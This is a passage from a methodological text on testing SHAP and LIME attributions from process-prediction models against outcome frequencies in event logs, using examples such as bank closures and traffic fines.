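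Janzing and colleagues also compared interventional and conditional attributions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements. They defined the correct attribution as an attribute's coefficient multiplied by the distance of the attribute's value from its average, and the interventional attributions came much closer to it. But for a linear model, this is the formula for the interventional Shapley value. The experiments therefore show how accurately the software estimates that value and how far the conditional value is from it. They don't establish which of the two an analyst should use.

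The main objection to interventional attributions is that they require predictions for combinations of values that do not occur. With one-hot columns, filling in each column separately can produce a prefix whose last event is two activities at once, or none. Jullum and colleagues argue that a model's output for such inputs has little practical relevance, since the training data contained nothing like them. Conditional attributions avoid such inputs but require estimating which values occur together, which is difficult when there are many attributes. If every value in a case is unique in the data, Sundararajan and Najmi's procedure gives all attributes the same attribution, regardless of how the model uses them.

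Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested both types in two contrasting situations, those of the refused loan applicant and the cancer researchers. For the applicant, they trained a model on data from a lending platform to predict default. They ranked each applicant's attributes by attribution, then set up to ten of them to the average value, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is expected because changing an attribute that the model does not use does not affect its prediction.

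Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional attribution identified more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes the model had left out. With an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, interventional attributions also reflected the correlations better. How well an attribution describes the data therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

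Researchers still disagree about which form of Shapley value to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most commonly used software packages use the interventional form. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops a method for conditional values but considers the choice unsettled because the two forms measure different things. In a study described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts found clearest treats all unknown attributes as independent. That variant also produces the most impossible combinations of attributes, so clarity is a poor basis for choosing a variant.

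Before comparing an attribution with a log, analysts need to know which type of attribution their software computed. According to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional form by default. An older option follows the paths through the decision trees and is meant to estimate conditional values, but Jullum and colleagues warn that it is often severely biased.

A conditional attribution is more likely to agree with the count, because the two have a term in common. But their agreement is less informative about the model, since it comes partly from associations in the log that would be there under any model. When attributes are dependent, an interventional attribution has no such link to the count, so it is less likely to agree automatically. If it disagrees, the reason may only be that the attribute occurs together with others that have a stronger effect.

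### Attributes that help without predicting anything

A model can also make good use of an attribute that, unlike the one in the broker example, has no association with the outcome. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications during holidays and 100 in ordinary weeks, and manually reviews 25 from each group. In ordinary weeks, an application is slow to reach the credit check only if it has a problem that will lead to a manual review. During holidays, every application is slow because the office is short of staff.

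A slow application in an ordinary week is therefore certain to be reviewed, but during holidays the chance is 25% whether or not the application is slow. A good model has to account for holidays when predicting from the delay. Statisticians call an attribute like "holiday" a suppressor because including it suppresses irrelevant variation in another attribute.

The review rate for holiday applications is 25%, the same as the base rate, so the frequencies show no association. The conditional attribution for "holiday" is −7.5 points. Adding "holiday" first leaves the prediction at 25%, but adding it after "slow" lowers the prediction from 40%, the review rate for all slow applications, to 25%. The attribution is the average of these two changes, 0 and −15 points. Because all holiday applications in this log are alike, a dashboard would show the same −7.5 points and present it as an influence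 claim that holidays lower the chance of a review. The interventional attribution would also require a prediction for a fast holiday application, and the log contains no such applications.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) works this out for numeric attributes. In its model, x₁ is the signal to be predicted plus noise, and x₂, the suppressor, is only noise. The two noise terms have correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best linear model gives x₁ a weight of α and x₂ a weight of −αc·s₁/s₂, which removes some of the noise from x₁. The average prediction for any given value of x₂ is zero, the same as the overall average, so the numeric equivalent of a count correctly shows no association. But the interventional attribution to x₂ is −αc·(s₁/s₂)·x₂, and the conditional attribution is generally not zero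 either. For some values of c, s₁ and s₂, the weight of x₂ is more than twice that of x₁ in magnitude, so discarding small attributions does not solve the problem.

Suppression can also reverse the sign of the attribution for an attribute that does predict the outcome. Martin and Haufe simulated patients whose risk of diabetes rises with body mass index, and explained the diagnosis using body mass index and two measures of blood sugar. A high body mass index had a positive context-free term but a negative Shapley value. Once the blood sugar is known, a high body mass index is another possible explanation for a high reading, so it makes diabetes less likely. A count of cases would contradict the attribution, even though the attribution is conditional and correctly computed.

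Some researchers conclude that explanations should not highlight suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls an attribute important only if it and the outcome are statistically dependent. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) call this requirement the statistical association property. A method has the property if a nonzero attribution always indicates an association between the attribute and the outcome. They list LIME and both forms of SHAP among the methods that lack it. For a single influence claim, comparing the frequency with the base rate directly tests this property and also checks that the direction matches.

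Their argument starts from how people use explanations. A doctor who sees age highlighted may conclude that age is related to the disease, even though the model uses age only to adjust blood pressure for its normal rise over a lifetime. Researchers may follow up an attribute that has nothing to do with the outcome, and managers may try to change it. If the bank's managers read that holidays lower the chance of a review, they might schedule difficult applications for the holidays, which would achieve nothing. Haufe and colleagues consider the property necessary for such uses, but not sufficient.

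One reply is that the explanation was supposed to describe the model, and the model does use the holiday. Someone who wants to know why two equally slow applications received predictions of 25% and 100% needs this information. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, accept part of this point, although they want to remove suppressors from explanations. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a simple linear model around a prediction, as LIME does, and then measures how each attribute varies with that linear model's output. They avoid using the recorded outcome in this second step because the result would then explain the task instead of the model.

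Haufe and colleagues answer that it is often unclear what "using" an attribute means. They describe a case in which the model subtracts a suppressor so completely that the model's output is independent of the suppressor. Similarly, the average prediction in the holiday log is 25% both during holidays and in ordinary weeks. This ambiguity matters when the attribute is protected, such as sex, because a large attribution could mean that a hiring model favours one sex, or that it removes an irrelevant difference between the sexes from some other measurement.

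*Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes an experiment on diabetes data altered so that age was no longer correlated with the disease. SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance, which the paper counts as an error. It is an error for a researcher looking for causes of diabetes, but a model can still use age in combination with other attributes after the correlation is removed, so the same attributions could correctly describe the model.

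The bank with two automatic checks is a more serious difficulty for the association property. Neither check is associated with the outcome on its own, but together they determine it completely. Applied to one attribute at a time, the property would rule out any explanation that includes either check. Gjølbye and colleagues use a test problem with the same structure and an added suppressor. PatternLocal reduces the suppressor's importance to almost zero and keeps the two attributes that together determine the outcome, even though neither is associated with it individually. Wilming and colleagues had left interactions to future work.

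Martin and Haufe acknowledge that looking at one attribute at a time is not enough, and propose using causal knowledge instead. Their cc-Shapley values measure how informative an attribute is about the outcome when the other attributes have been set from outside rather than observed. In the holiday example, setting an application to "slow" by hand would give no information about why it was slow, so the holiday would receive no credit. The two checks would keep their credit because both have a causal link to the outcome. The analyst needs a diagram of what causes what in the process, which Martin and Haufe concede is usually hard to obtain. The method also has to fit two models for every attribute and every set of other attributes.

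Without one, a count can still help distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut, which is an attribute that happens to go along with the outcome in the training data and that the model exploits. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that attribution methods cannot tell the two apart, but their frequencies differ. The word "Posting", a shortcut in the classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues, occurred almost only in messages of one class. A pure suppressor, like the holiday, has a frequency at the base rate.

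The frequency for each of the two automatic checks is also at the base rate, so the analyst has to count how often the attributes occur together. All of the holiday applications were slow, compared with a quarter of the others, which suggests that the model uses the holiday to correct its prediction for the delay. The second check flags half of the applications whether or not the first one does, so an attribution to it cannot come from such a correction and points to an interaction.

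## Turning an explanation into a claim that can be counted

Before counting any cases, an analyst has to write the explanation as a complete statement, because chart labels are too ambiguous. One bar in the 2022 study of the Italian bank is labelled "weekday = Saturday". This could mean that the latest event took place on a Saturday or that at least one event so far did, and the two meanings select different cases. Galanti and colleagues used the broader meaning in their text, but someone who saw only the chart would have to guess.

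### The template

A complete claim has this form: when *attribute* has *value* at *position* in the case, it *raises or lowers* the predicted *outcome* by *size* in *unit*, compared with *baseline*. The table fills in this form for two explanations from the bank's log, one for a single running case and one averaged over many predictions.

| Field | Local explanation (LSTM, 2020) | Averaged explanation (CatBoost, 2022) |
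|---|---|---|
| Attribute | role of the person handling the event | closure type |
| Value | director | Inheritance |
| Position | latest event | any, since the value holds for the whole case |
| Outcome | time left after the latest event | time left after each event |
| Direction | raises | raises |
| Size | not given | a little over 2 |
| Unit | days | days |
| Baseline | average prediction | average prediction |
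| Scope | one case, predicted to take 5 more days | all test prefixes with this closure type |

Galanti and colleagues listed no sizes for running cases, so an analyst can test only the direction of the local claim. A single case also has no frequency, so the analyst has to extend the claim to all past cases at the point where a director has just handled an event. Either the extended claim or the attribution for this one case may be correct when the other is wrong.

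Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, used similar fields to check written explanations. One language model turned a table of SHAP values into a short narrative, and another extracted each attribute's rank, sign and value from the narrative to compare with the table. Because an attribute that raises the chance of "yes" lowers the chance of "no", they stated every sign relative to the same outcome. They also separately recorded any reason the narrative added. Recording reasons separately is useful for process explanations too. For example, Galanti and colleagues (2022) wrote that closures initiated by the bank cost less because the director rarely has to evaluate them carefully. Comparing costs tests only whether these closures cost less, so checking the reason requires a separate claim about how often the director evaluates them.

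### Claims in awkward forms

Claims of the form **"attribute is not v"** come from one-hot columns that hold a 0. One test is enough for both "closure type is Inheritance" and "closure type is not Inheritance". Inheritances took 29 days, 13.5 more than the average closure, so the other closures had to be below the average, and they were 1.5 days below it. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) describe an explanation that attributes a patient's low predicted risk of lung cancer both to "smoker = no" being 1 and to "smoker = yes" being 0. Counting both claims as successes would inflate the result.

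When an attribute has more than two values, "is not v" groups together cases with different values. For one running case, the 2020 model predicted a back-office adjustment partly because the closure reason was not "Client lost". But one of the other closure reasons, that the customer keeps another account in the same department, lowered the predicted chance of an adjustment. The bank also knows the reason for only 79% of closures, so the analyst has to decide whether a missing reason counts as "not Client lost".

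A single attribution for the whole attribute would be simpler. Hwang and colleagues add up the attributions of the attribute's columns, but *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) calls this "generally not justified and false". Suppose a prediction rises by 30 points only when two closure-type columns and the handler's role are all known. As three players, they receive 10 points each, so closure type totals 20. If the two columns are treated as one player, closure type and role receive 15 each. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) recommends the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for grouped players. The 2022 study avoided the problem because CatBoost accepts a categorical attribute as a single column.

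**Numeric ranges.** Some labels in the 2020 study, such as "Low value of AMOUNT_REQ", give no bounds, so nobody can count the cases they cover. The 2022 study gives bounds, but they come from a decision tree that predicted the outcome from the attribute alone. The tree places its cuts where the outcomes differ most, so a count on the same cases will exaggerate the difference. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a similar warning about measuring how informative a credit attribute is. Choosing the bounds from one set of cases and counting in another avoids this problem.

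The claim should also record whether the analyst formed the ranges before or after computing the attribution. Hwang and colleagues explained one person's income prediction, first with exact age and then with age grouped into 12 ranges. The model stayed the same, but the attribution to age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first to fifth in importance among the attributes.

**Activity counts.** A column may hold the number of times an activity has occurred so far, as in *Object-centric Process Predictive Analytics* (2022). In the log of five loan applications, "Request documents = 1" is true of case 2 only from day 2 until day 6, when Ana requests documents again. An analyst who looked at finished cases would find a count of 2 and leave this case out. The claim should therefore include "so far" and specify "exactly one" or "at least one".

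Analysts often add engineered features to a log, such as the elapsed time or the cost to date. In the help-desk log, CatBoost predicted 16 fewer remaining days for tickets that had been open for more than 960.51 hours, or about 40 days. To check this claim, the analyst has to measure the time left from the moment a ticket passes 40 days. Comparing total durations would contradict the claim even if it is correct, because these tickets necessarily last longer in total than tickets that closed earlier.

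Other claims of this kind are bound to pass the count. Participants in the user test of the bank's dashboard did worst, at 58%, when explaining "Current Cost > 18.82", and one did not understand how cost could influence cost. An average closure costs 12.86 euros in total, so if the cost to date never falls, every closure that has already cost more than 18.82 euros will end above the average. Counting could only confirm a claim that this feature raises the total cost, so the analyst should mark the claim as true by arithmetic and leave it out of the results.

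For one case in 2020, the explanation for a longer remaining time was "ROLE!=BACK-OFFICE (-1) AND ACTIVITY!=Service closure Request with BO responsibility (-1)", where (-1) means the event before the latest one. Galanti and colleagues describe this as two explanations, so it needs two counts, even though the "AND" suggests a single claim about cases that meet both conditions.

A claim about a joint effect needs an attribution for the group as a whole. Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, argue that the effect of an activity often depends on the activities around it. They divide each trace into segments where the usual order of activities changes, and compute one attribution per segment. In a Dutch loan log, segments in which the bank repeatedly created offers pushed the prediction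 towards cancellation. An analyst could turn this into "at least two offers among the first 30 events raise the chance of cancellation". The study's baseline is the prediction for an artificial trace made up of the most common values and averages, so the attribution sizes are not deviations from the average prediction.

Some attributes belong together because one follows from the others. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a borrower's balance, credit limit and utilisation as one block, since utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. A case's start time, latest event time and elapsed time are linked in the same way.

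### What an average hides

Each cell of the 2020 heatmap shows only a net count of prefixes. The cell for the back-office role at the latest event is −28,255, which could mean that the role lowered 28,255 predictions and raised none, or that it lowered 35,000 and raised 6,745.

An activity's effect on a prediction can change sign with its position, and an average over positions can hide this. In the Dutch loan process, the LSTM predicted a longer remaining time when the latest event was "Completeren aanvraag" (completing the application), and a shorter one when that activity was further back. Both effects make sense because the activity comes early in the process, but their average might be close to zero.

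A few large values can also determine a mean. If an attribute value lowers the prediction by one day in nine cases and raises it by 20 days in a tenth, the average attribution is +1.1 days, although the claim that the value raises the prediction is wrong for nine of the ten cases. The bank's dashboard also lets users sort by the median, here −1 day. The share of cases with a positive attribution is worth recording next to every average. If that share is close to half, the analyst should split the claim, for example by position, before counting.

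### Direction, size and scale

The direction of an attribution is easier to test than its size, because the frequency only has to be on the correct side of the base rate. Testing size would require the attribution and the difference in frequency to measure the same quantity, and they rarely do when attributes are related. In the Volvo log, CatBoost's explanations added 8 days to the predicted remaining time for incidents in South Korea and 6 days for those in Turkey. Past incidents took about 16 days in South Korea and 19 in Turkey, against an average of 12. Both directions agree with the log, but Turkey has the smaller attribution and the longer duration. A test of size would count this as a failure, although the model may assign part of Turkey's delay to other attributes.

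Sizes also depend more on technical choices. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped people's ages into three, five or ten ranges and gave a fixed model the midpoint of each person's range instead of their age. The median change in the SHAP attribution to age was between 2.4 and 59 times the change from simply rerunning SHAP, while the ranking of the attributes hardly changed. Patel also notes that SHAP values and LIME coefficients can have different units, in this case probability and slope per standard deviation of the attribute, respectively.

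Even the direction of an attribute's effect can depend on the scale used for the model's output. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared Shapley values for the same model's probabilities, log odds (the logarithm of the chance that the outcome occurs divided by the chance that it does not) and yes-or-no decisions, and found that both the sign of an attribute's value and which attribute mattered most could differ between them.

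Suppose a model uses only the closure type, and three equally common types have predicted chances of 1%, 20% and 60%. The average is 27%, so the middle type lowers the prediction by 7 points. In log odds, however, the three predictions are −4.60, −1.39 and 0.41, with an average of −1.86, so the middle type raises the prediction by 0.47. If the model is correct, the outcome occurs in 20% of cases of this type and 27% of all cases. These frequencies would support the attribution in probabilities and contradict the one in log odds, although both attributions are correct.

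*Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) points out that a given change in log odds does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, an increase of 0.81 in log odds raises a risk from 10% to 20%. The same increase would raise a risk from 50% to 69%.

The attribution of 0.70 for Bank Recess shows what happens when the scale remains unclear. In 2022, Galanti and colleagues called it a high probability that a closure would need the director's authorisation, and confirmed it with the observed 71%. Yet they define an attribution as a deviation from the average. They also write that the values on the axis were probabilities from 0 to 1, which they shifted to a range from −1 to +1, but they do not give the formula. The number could mean several things:

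| If 0.70 is | Meaning for Bank Recess | Comparable figure from the log |
|---|---|---|
| a probability | 70% chance of authorisation | frequency: 71% |
| a probability p, rescaled as 2p − 1 | 85% chance of authorisation | frequency: 71% |
| an attribution in probability | 70 points added to the prediction | frequency minus base rate: at most 56 points |
| an attribution in log odds | odds doubled, for example from 20% to 33% | log odds of the frequency minus log odds of the base rate |

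The figures 70 and 71 nearly match only if the chart's number is an ordinary probability. But the same chart gives Porting a value of −0.80, which the paper calls a "very high negative probability", and probabilities cannot be negative. If the number is instead an attribution, measured as a change in probability, the sizes cannot match, because the frequency exceeds the base rate by at most 56 points. This assumes that the counts cover the whole log, which puts the base rate at 16% or more. The paper also applies the probability reading inconsistently, since it accepts a frequency of 3% as support for a value of 0.65 in the traffic-fine log.

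Rescaling can also affect the direction. With the formula 2p − 1, zero stands for a probability of 50% instead of the average prediction. A closure type with a 30% chance would appear as −0.40 even if the base rate were 20%, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that it lowers the chance.

Users can often work out which scale the attributions use from a single prediction, by adding them to the baseline and checking whether the sum equals the predicted probability or its log odds. If it equals neither, someone has probably rescaled the numbers or left some out.

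### Two discrepancies in the 2020 study

Writing a claim out in full also makes it easier to notice when an explanation and its supporting figure do not belong together. The 2020 study has two such discrepancies:

| | Explanation | Figure offered in support |
|---|---|---|
| Help-desk tickets | seriousness 1 lowers the predicted remaining time, seriousness 2 raises it | tickets with seriousness 1 take 6 days more in total than those with seriousness 2 |
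| Volvo incidents | product 776 raises the chance of the status "Wait - User" | 66% of cases with product 778 had this status |

Galanti and colleagues present the six days for the help-desk tickets as confirmation, so they may have written "more" instead of "less" or swapped the two levels. Both statements could also be correct, because one is about remaining time and the other about total duration. For the Volvo incidents, either product number could be a typing error, or the researchers may have counted the wrong product. The cause is not clear from the text in either case. The template would have put "lowers" next to "+6 days" and "776" next to "778" before the analyst decided whether the log supported the explanation.

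### Choosing which claims to test

The share of agreements describes only the claims tested. Testing every claim covers the whole explanation, but there can be very many. The bank's log has 15 activities, 654 resources and 3 roles, which gives 672 one-hot columns per event and 3,360 for the latest five events. Many of the resulting claims are "is" and "is not" duplicates, and many have attributions so close to zero that their direction means little. An analyst can set a minimum attribution size, but the result then applies only to claims above it. The 2020 heatmap already leaves out some claims in this way, since the user sets a threshold that removes attributions close to the average.

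Checking a random sample of claims takes less work than checking them all, and still gives an estimate of the share that agree with the log. If 40 of 50 independent claims agree, the share among all claims is probably between 67% and 89%. The analyst should merge duplicates before sampling, and can then sample large and small attributions separately so that both are included. The analyst has to draw the sample before counting. Patel followed this order when choosing whose predictions to explain. He drew 120 people in total at random from the two income groups, and fixed all settings before looking at the final results.

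Testing only the strongest claims makes sense if managers will see no others, as on a chart sorted by average attribution. The share of agreements is then likely to be higher than for the whole explanation, because the direction of a large influence is easier to confirm than the direction of a tiny one. Rare values can also be overrepresented among the strongest claims, because an average over few cases is more likely to be extreme.

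Whichever method the analyst uses, they should finalize the list of claims before counting anything and report every claim on it, including those that can't be tested. An analyst who adds claims after looking at the log will tend to add ones the log supports. In a long list, some claims will also agree or disagree with the log by chance, so the results need a statistical correction.

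## Choosing which cases to count and what to compare them with

Two analysts can check the same claim against the same log and reach opposite verdicts, because one counts every case with the attribute value and the other counts only the cases that were still running at that point. Such choices matter a great deal in a public log of traffic fines from an Italian municipality, which De Leoni and Mannhardt published as *Road Traffic Fine Management Process* (2015) and which covers January 2000 to June 2013. Using this log, Galanti and colleagues accepted frequencies of 7% and 3% as support for opposite claims.

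A case starts when the police create a fine. *RapidProM* (2017) describes what should happen next. The driver can pay immediately. Otherwise the municipality sends the fine to the driver's home, and the driver has 60 days to pay or appeal to the prefecture, the local office of the national government. If the fine remains unpaid, it goes to a credit collection agency. According to *Time and Activity Sequence Prediction of Business Process Instances* (2016), the fine doubles after the 60 days, and the driver can pay at any time. The outcome to predict is whether the fine will go to collection.

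### Cases, prefixes or events

In the 2020 heatmap, "closure type is not Inheritance" has a score of −71,598. Its magnitude exceeds the bank log's 32,429 cases because Galanti and colleagues counted prefixes, each consisting of a case's events up to a given point. Each event ends one prefix, so the log's 212,721 events give 212,721 prefixes, an average of 6.6 per case.

Even then, it is unclear which cases the number covers. The test cases were a third of the log, and a third of the log would contain about 70,900 prefixes, including inheritances, to which the statement does not apply. Either the test cases were longer than average or the heatmap covers more than the test cases. A reader could tell which if the chart gave the number of cases next to the number of prefixes.

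The unit also affects the base rate. *Interest-Driven Discovery of Local Process Models* (2017) reports 150,370 cases and 561,470 events in the traffic-fine log. Kovács and Jlidi (2024), in *Navigating Process Mining*, list how the cases end, and 58,997 end with credit collection. Of these, 56,482 follow the same five-step path, which makes up 38% of the log's cases (the paper gives 2.8% by mistake). Each case on this path has four prefixes that stop before collection, and each of the other 2,515 has at least one.

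| Unit | Collection still to come | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, from the start | 58,997 | 150,370 | 39% |
| Prefixes of running cases | at least 228,443 | 411,100 | at least 55% |
| All prefixes, including complete traces | at least 228,443 | 561,470 | at least 40% |

An attribute value with a frequency of 50% would be above the base rate for cases but below the base rate for running prefixes. The prefix base rate is higher because fines that go to collection pass through more steps than fines that drivers pay immediately.

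Counting prefixes matches the explanation's weighting, because the baseline and the average attribution on a dashboard are both averages over prefixes and so give long cases the same extra weight. Counting cases is useful to managers, who usually want to know how many fines will go to collection. It also avoids overstating the evidence, since all prefixes of a case share one ending. Counting events suits claims about individual steps, but it counts a driver who pays in three instalments three times.

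For most claims, the analyst can combine these advantages by taking only the first prefix in each case at which the value holds and recording what happened afterwards. If the value can hold at many points in a case and the analyst wants to include them all, they can weight each prefix by one divided by the number of qualifying prefixes in its case, so that each case has a total weight of one.

### The latest event or anywhere in the case

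The model's encoding determines what an attribute can refer to. In 2022, Galanti and colleagues tried several encodings for CatBoost. For credit collection, they chose the attributes of the latest event plus a count of each activity so far. With this encoding, "activity = Payment" means that the latest event is a payment. Earlier payments appear only in the payment count, which has its own attribution. A frequency for "activity = Payment" should therefore describe cases at the moment of a payment.

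Claims about earlier events need a different count. "Anywhere in the case" can mean anywhere in the events so far, which are available to the model, or anywhere in the finished case, including later events that are not. The second is easier to compute because the analyst only has to search each complete trace for the activity, but it can produce a difference that has nothing to do with the activity.

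In the log of five loan applications, cases 2 and 4 include a request for documents. They took 11 days on average, compared with 4.7 days for the other three, a gap of 6.3 days. But case 5 had closed by day 2, when Ana made the first request in each of cases 2 and 4, so it could not have received one. Among applications still open after day 2, those with a request took another 9 days on average and those without took another 4, a gap of 5 days. Epidemiologists call the error in the first comparison immortal time bias, because patients must survive until they receive a treatment to be counted as treated.

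### Running or completed cases

Only completed cases have a known outcome, but the claim is about running ones. The analyst therefore has to take completed cases and look at each as it stood at some point while it was still running. This rules out using the complete trace. *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction* (Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2023) excludes it by defining a prefix as shorter than its trace. The definitions in the 2022 study include the complete trace and set its outcome to "no", since no activity can follow the last event.

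For the traffic fines, including complete traces lowers the base rate for prefixes by 27%. The effect on individual activities can be much larger. When complete traces are included, collection almost never follows an activity that usually ends the case. Excluding them leaves only the unusual cases in which something followed that activity.

A dashboard of running cases over-represents cases that stay open for a long time. For example, a fine that stays open for two years is on the dashboard about 100 times as long as one that the driver pays within a week. If the explanation averages over today's open cases, the analyst should compare it with past cases that had been open for similar lengths of time.

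### Training or held-out cases

Held-out cases are better for exposing accidental associations, but using them lowers the support. The traffic-fine study reports 541 cases with an appeal to a judge, and a held-out third of the log would contain only about 180 of them. An analyst can base the verdict on the held-out frequency and give the whole-log frequency beside it, labelled as such.

Held-out cases may also repeat sequences of activities from the training cases. Abb and colleagues divided five public logs, including logs of Dutch loan applications and Volvo incidents, into training and test cases. In every log, more than 80% of the test prefixes had the same activities in the same order as some training prefix. A simple program that looked up the most common continuation in the training data was almost as accurate as a recent neural network at predicting the next activity. The traffic-fine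 log is probably similar, because Kovács and Jlidi found only 231 different paths in its 150,370 cases.

This overlap distorts a frequency less than it distorts a measure of accuracy. Two fines can go through the same steps and still end differently, so each held-out case adds information about how often an outcome follows. But agreement in such cases gives little reason to expect agreement in unfamiliar kinds of cases. Abb and colleagues compared only the order of activities, so a prefix they counted as a repeat could still have a new amount or a new handler.

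### A random or a time-based split

A random split puts cases from all years into both the training set and the held-out set. A time-based split uses older cases for training and holds out the most recent ones, which is closer to how an organisation would use the model.

The two splits suit different purposes if the process has changed. Abb and colleagues give an invented log in which activity C always follows B until 2023, when D replaces C. A model trained on the earlier cases would predict C after B, and the explanation would be that B raises the chance of C. Held-out cases from 2023 would contradict this claim, even though it describes the model correctly. A random split is a fairer test of the explanation because the model learned from the same mixture of years as the held-out cases. Recent cases are more relevant to deciding whether to act on the claim today. If the frequencies from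 the two splits differ, the process has changed, which is worth reporting separately.

Splitting cases into training and test sets by start date still leaks some information between them. Traffic fine cases in the 2022 study lasted 384 days on average, so many training cases that began before the split would end after it. Abb and colleagues describe a method by Weytjens and De Weerdt that removes this overlap by ensuring that training and test prefixes cover separate periods. Identical sequences of activities can still occur in both sets.

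Teinemaa and colleagues note that waiting times depend strongly on how many cases are in progress. If most cases with a certain value come from a busy month, the analyst should compare their durations with those of other cases from that month.

### Unfinished cases

A log usually stops while some cases are still open. In the traffic-fine log, 20,755 cases end when the municipality sends the fine, with no payment, appeal or collection recorded. The analyst can treat them in several ways:

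| Treatment of the 20,755 cases | Base rate of collection |
|---|---|
| Count them as not collected | 39% |
| Leave them out | 46% |
| Assume that all of them later went to collection | 53% |

Researchers who use this log to test prediction methods seem to have left out these 20,755 cases. Teinemaa and colleagues and *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) both use 129,615 cases, exactly the number that remains. *Fire Now, Fire Later* gives the share with collection as 0.46, which matches the table. The same figures show that the group without collection includes another 3,417 cases whose last recorded step belongs to an appeal. Teinemaa and colleagues describe that group as fines repaid in full, which may not be true of the appeals.

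Leaving out unfinished cases is reasonable if they are a random selection, but they rarely are. Among fines from the last months of a log, those that drivers paid immediately are finished, while those on their way to collection are still open. If the analyst removes the open ones, recent fines will appear to go to collection less often than they do. A time-based split makes this worse because it puts the recent cases in the test set.

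Selecting cases by start date avoids the problem. The analyst drops every case that began too late to be expected to finish before the log ends, even if it did finish. For fines, the cut-off would have to be well over a year before June 2013. The start dates also show whether the 20,755 cases are really unfinished. If those cases began throughout the 13 years, most were not waiting for anything, and the municipality may have dismissed the fines or failed to record the payments.

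### Information recorded after the prediction

A finished case contains information that was not available to the model while the case was running. For example, *Interest-Driven Discovery of Local Process Models* explains that the event "Add penalty" updates the amount of a traffic fine when a driver has not paid in time. Suppose a model predicts a higher chance of collection for fines above 60 euros. An analyst who selects cases by their final amount will include 40-euro fines that a penalty raised to 80 euros. The drivers who received these fines had already failed to pay in time, so the frequency of collection will be high even if the original amount makes no difference.

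Other values may be missing until a certain step. The 2022 study found that notification type C, which it links to parking tickets, lowers the predicted chance of collection by 0.80. Kovács and Jlidi print the two events of one fine, its creation and its dispatch, and neither event has a notification type. If the municipality records the type only at a later step, the cases with a known type are those that reached that step. Before counting, the analyst should find the event at which each value first appears and use only what the log contained at the time of the prediction.

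### Three comparison groups

The simplest comparison is between the frequency among cases with the value and the frequency among all cases. This fits a Shapley attribution best because the attribution's baseline also includes the cases with the value. Alternatively, the analyst can compare cases that have the value with cases that don't. These two groups share no cases, which simplifies statistical tests.

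Write p for the frequency among cases with the value, q for the frequency among the others, and s for the share of cases that have the value. The base rate is s·p + (1 − s)·q, so

p − base rate = (1 − s) × (p − q)

The two comparisons always agree in direction, and they give similar differences when the value is rare. Inheritances make up about a tenth of the bank's closures, and they differ by 13.5 days from the average closure and by 15 days from the other closures. When half of the cases have the value, the difference from the other cases is twice the difference from the base rate.

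The third option is to compare with other cases at the same stage, which can reverse the direction of the difference. Suppose drivers pay 500 of 1,000 fines immediately, and the municipality sends out the other 500. Drivers appeal against 100 of these, and 60 of the appealed fines go to collection. Of the 400 sent out without an appeal, 340 go to collection. Appealed fines therefore go to collection more often than all fines without an appeal (60% against 38%), but less often than fines that were sent out and not appealed (85%).

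| Comparison group | Fines | Sent to collection | Share | Fines with an appeal (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 20 points higher |
| All others | 900 | 340 | 38% | 22 points higher |
| Others at the same stage | 400 | 340 | 85% | 25 points lower |

Fines with an appeal go to collection more often than fines in general because drivers who pay immediately never appeal. But among fines that the municipality has sent out, those with an appeal go to collection less often than those without one. A model whose inputs include whether the municipality has sent the fine could therefore correctly give the appeal a negative attribution, and comparing appealed fines with all fines would contradict that attribution.

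Comparing cases at the same stage is therefore the better test for activities, handlers and anything else that occurs only at certain points. For an attribute known from the start, such as vehicle type, the analyst can count every case from its first event without adjusting for stage. A stage can be a number of events, a time since the start or a milestone such as "sent but not yet paid". The analyst should choose the definition before looking at the results. The analyst can also compare cases within groups that share other attributes, but this is more useful for finding the cause of a disagreement.

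### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

There are three common ways to compare two frequencies. If q now stands for the frequency in whichever comparison group the analyst has chosen, they are:

- difference = p − q
- ratio = p / q
- odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

The difference, the ratio and the odds ratio always agree in direction. When the difference is positive, the other two are above 1. An analyst who tests only the direction of a claim can therefore use any of them.

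When checking the size of an attribution, the frequencies should be compared on the attribution's own scale. The difference in frequencies suits an attribution in probability, and the logarithm of the odds ratio suits one in log odds. The ratio of the frequencies is easy to read but matches neither scale. It also makes small changes in rare outcomes look large, since an increase from 0.1% to 0.3% triples the chance but adds only 0.2 percentage points.

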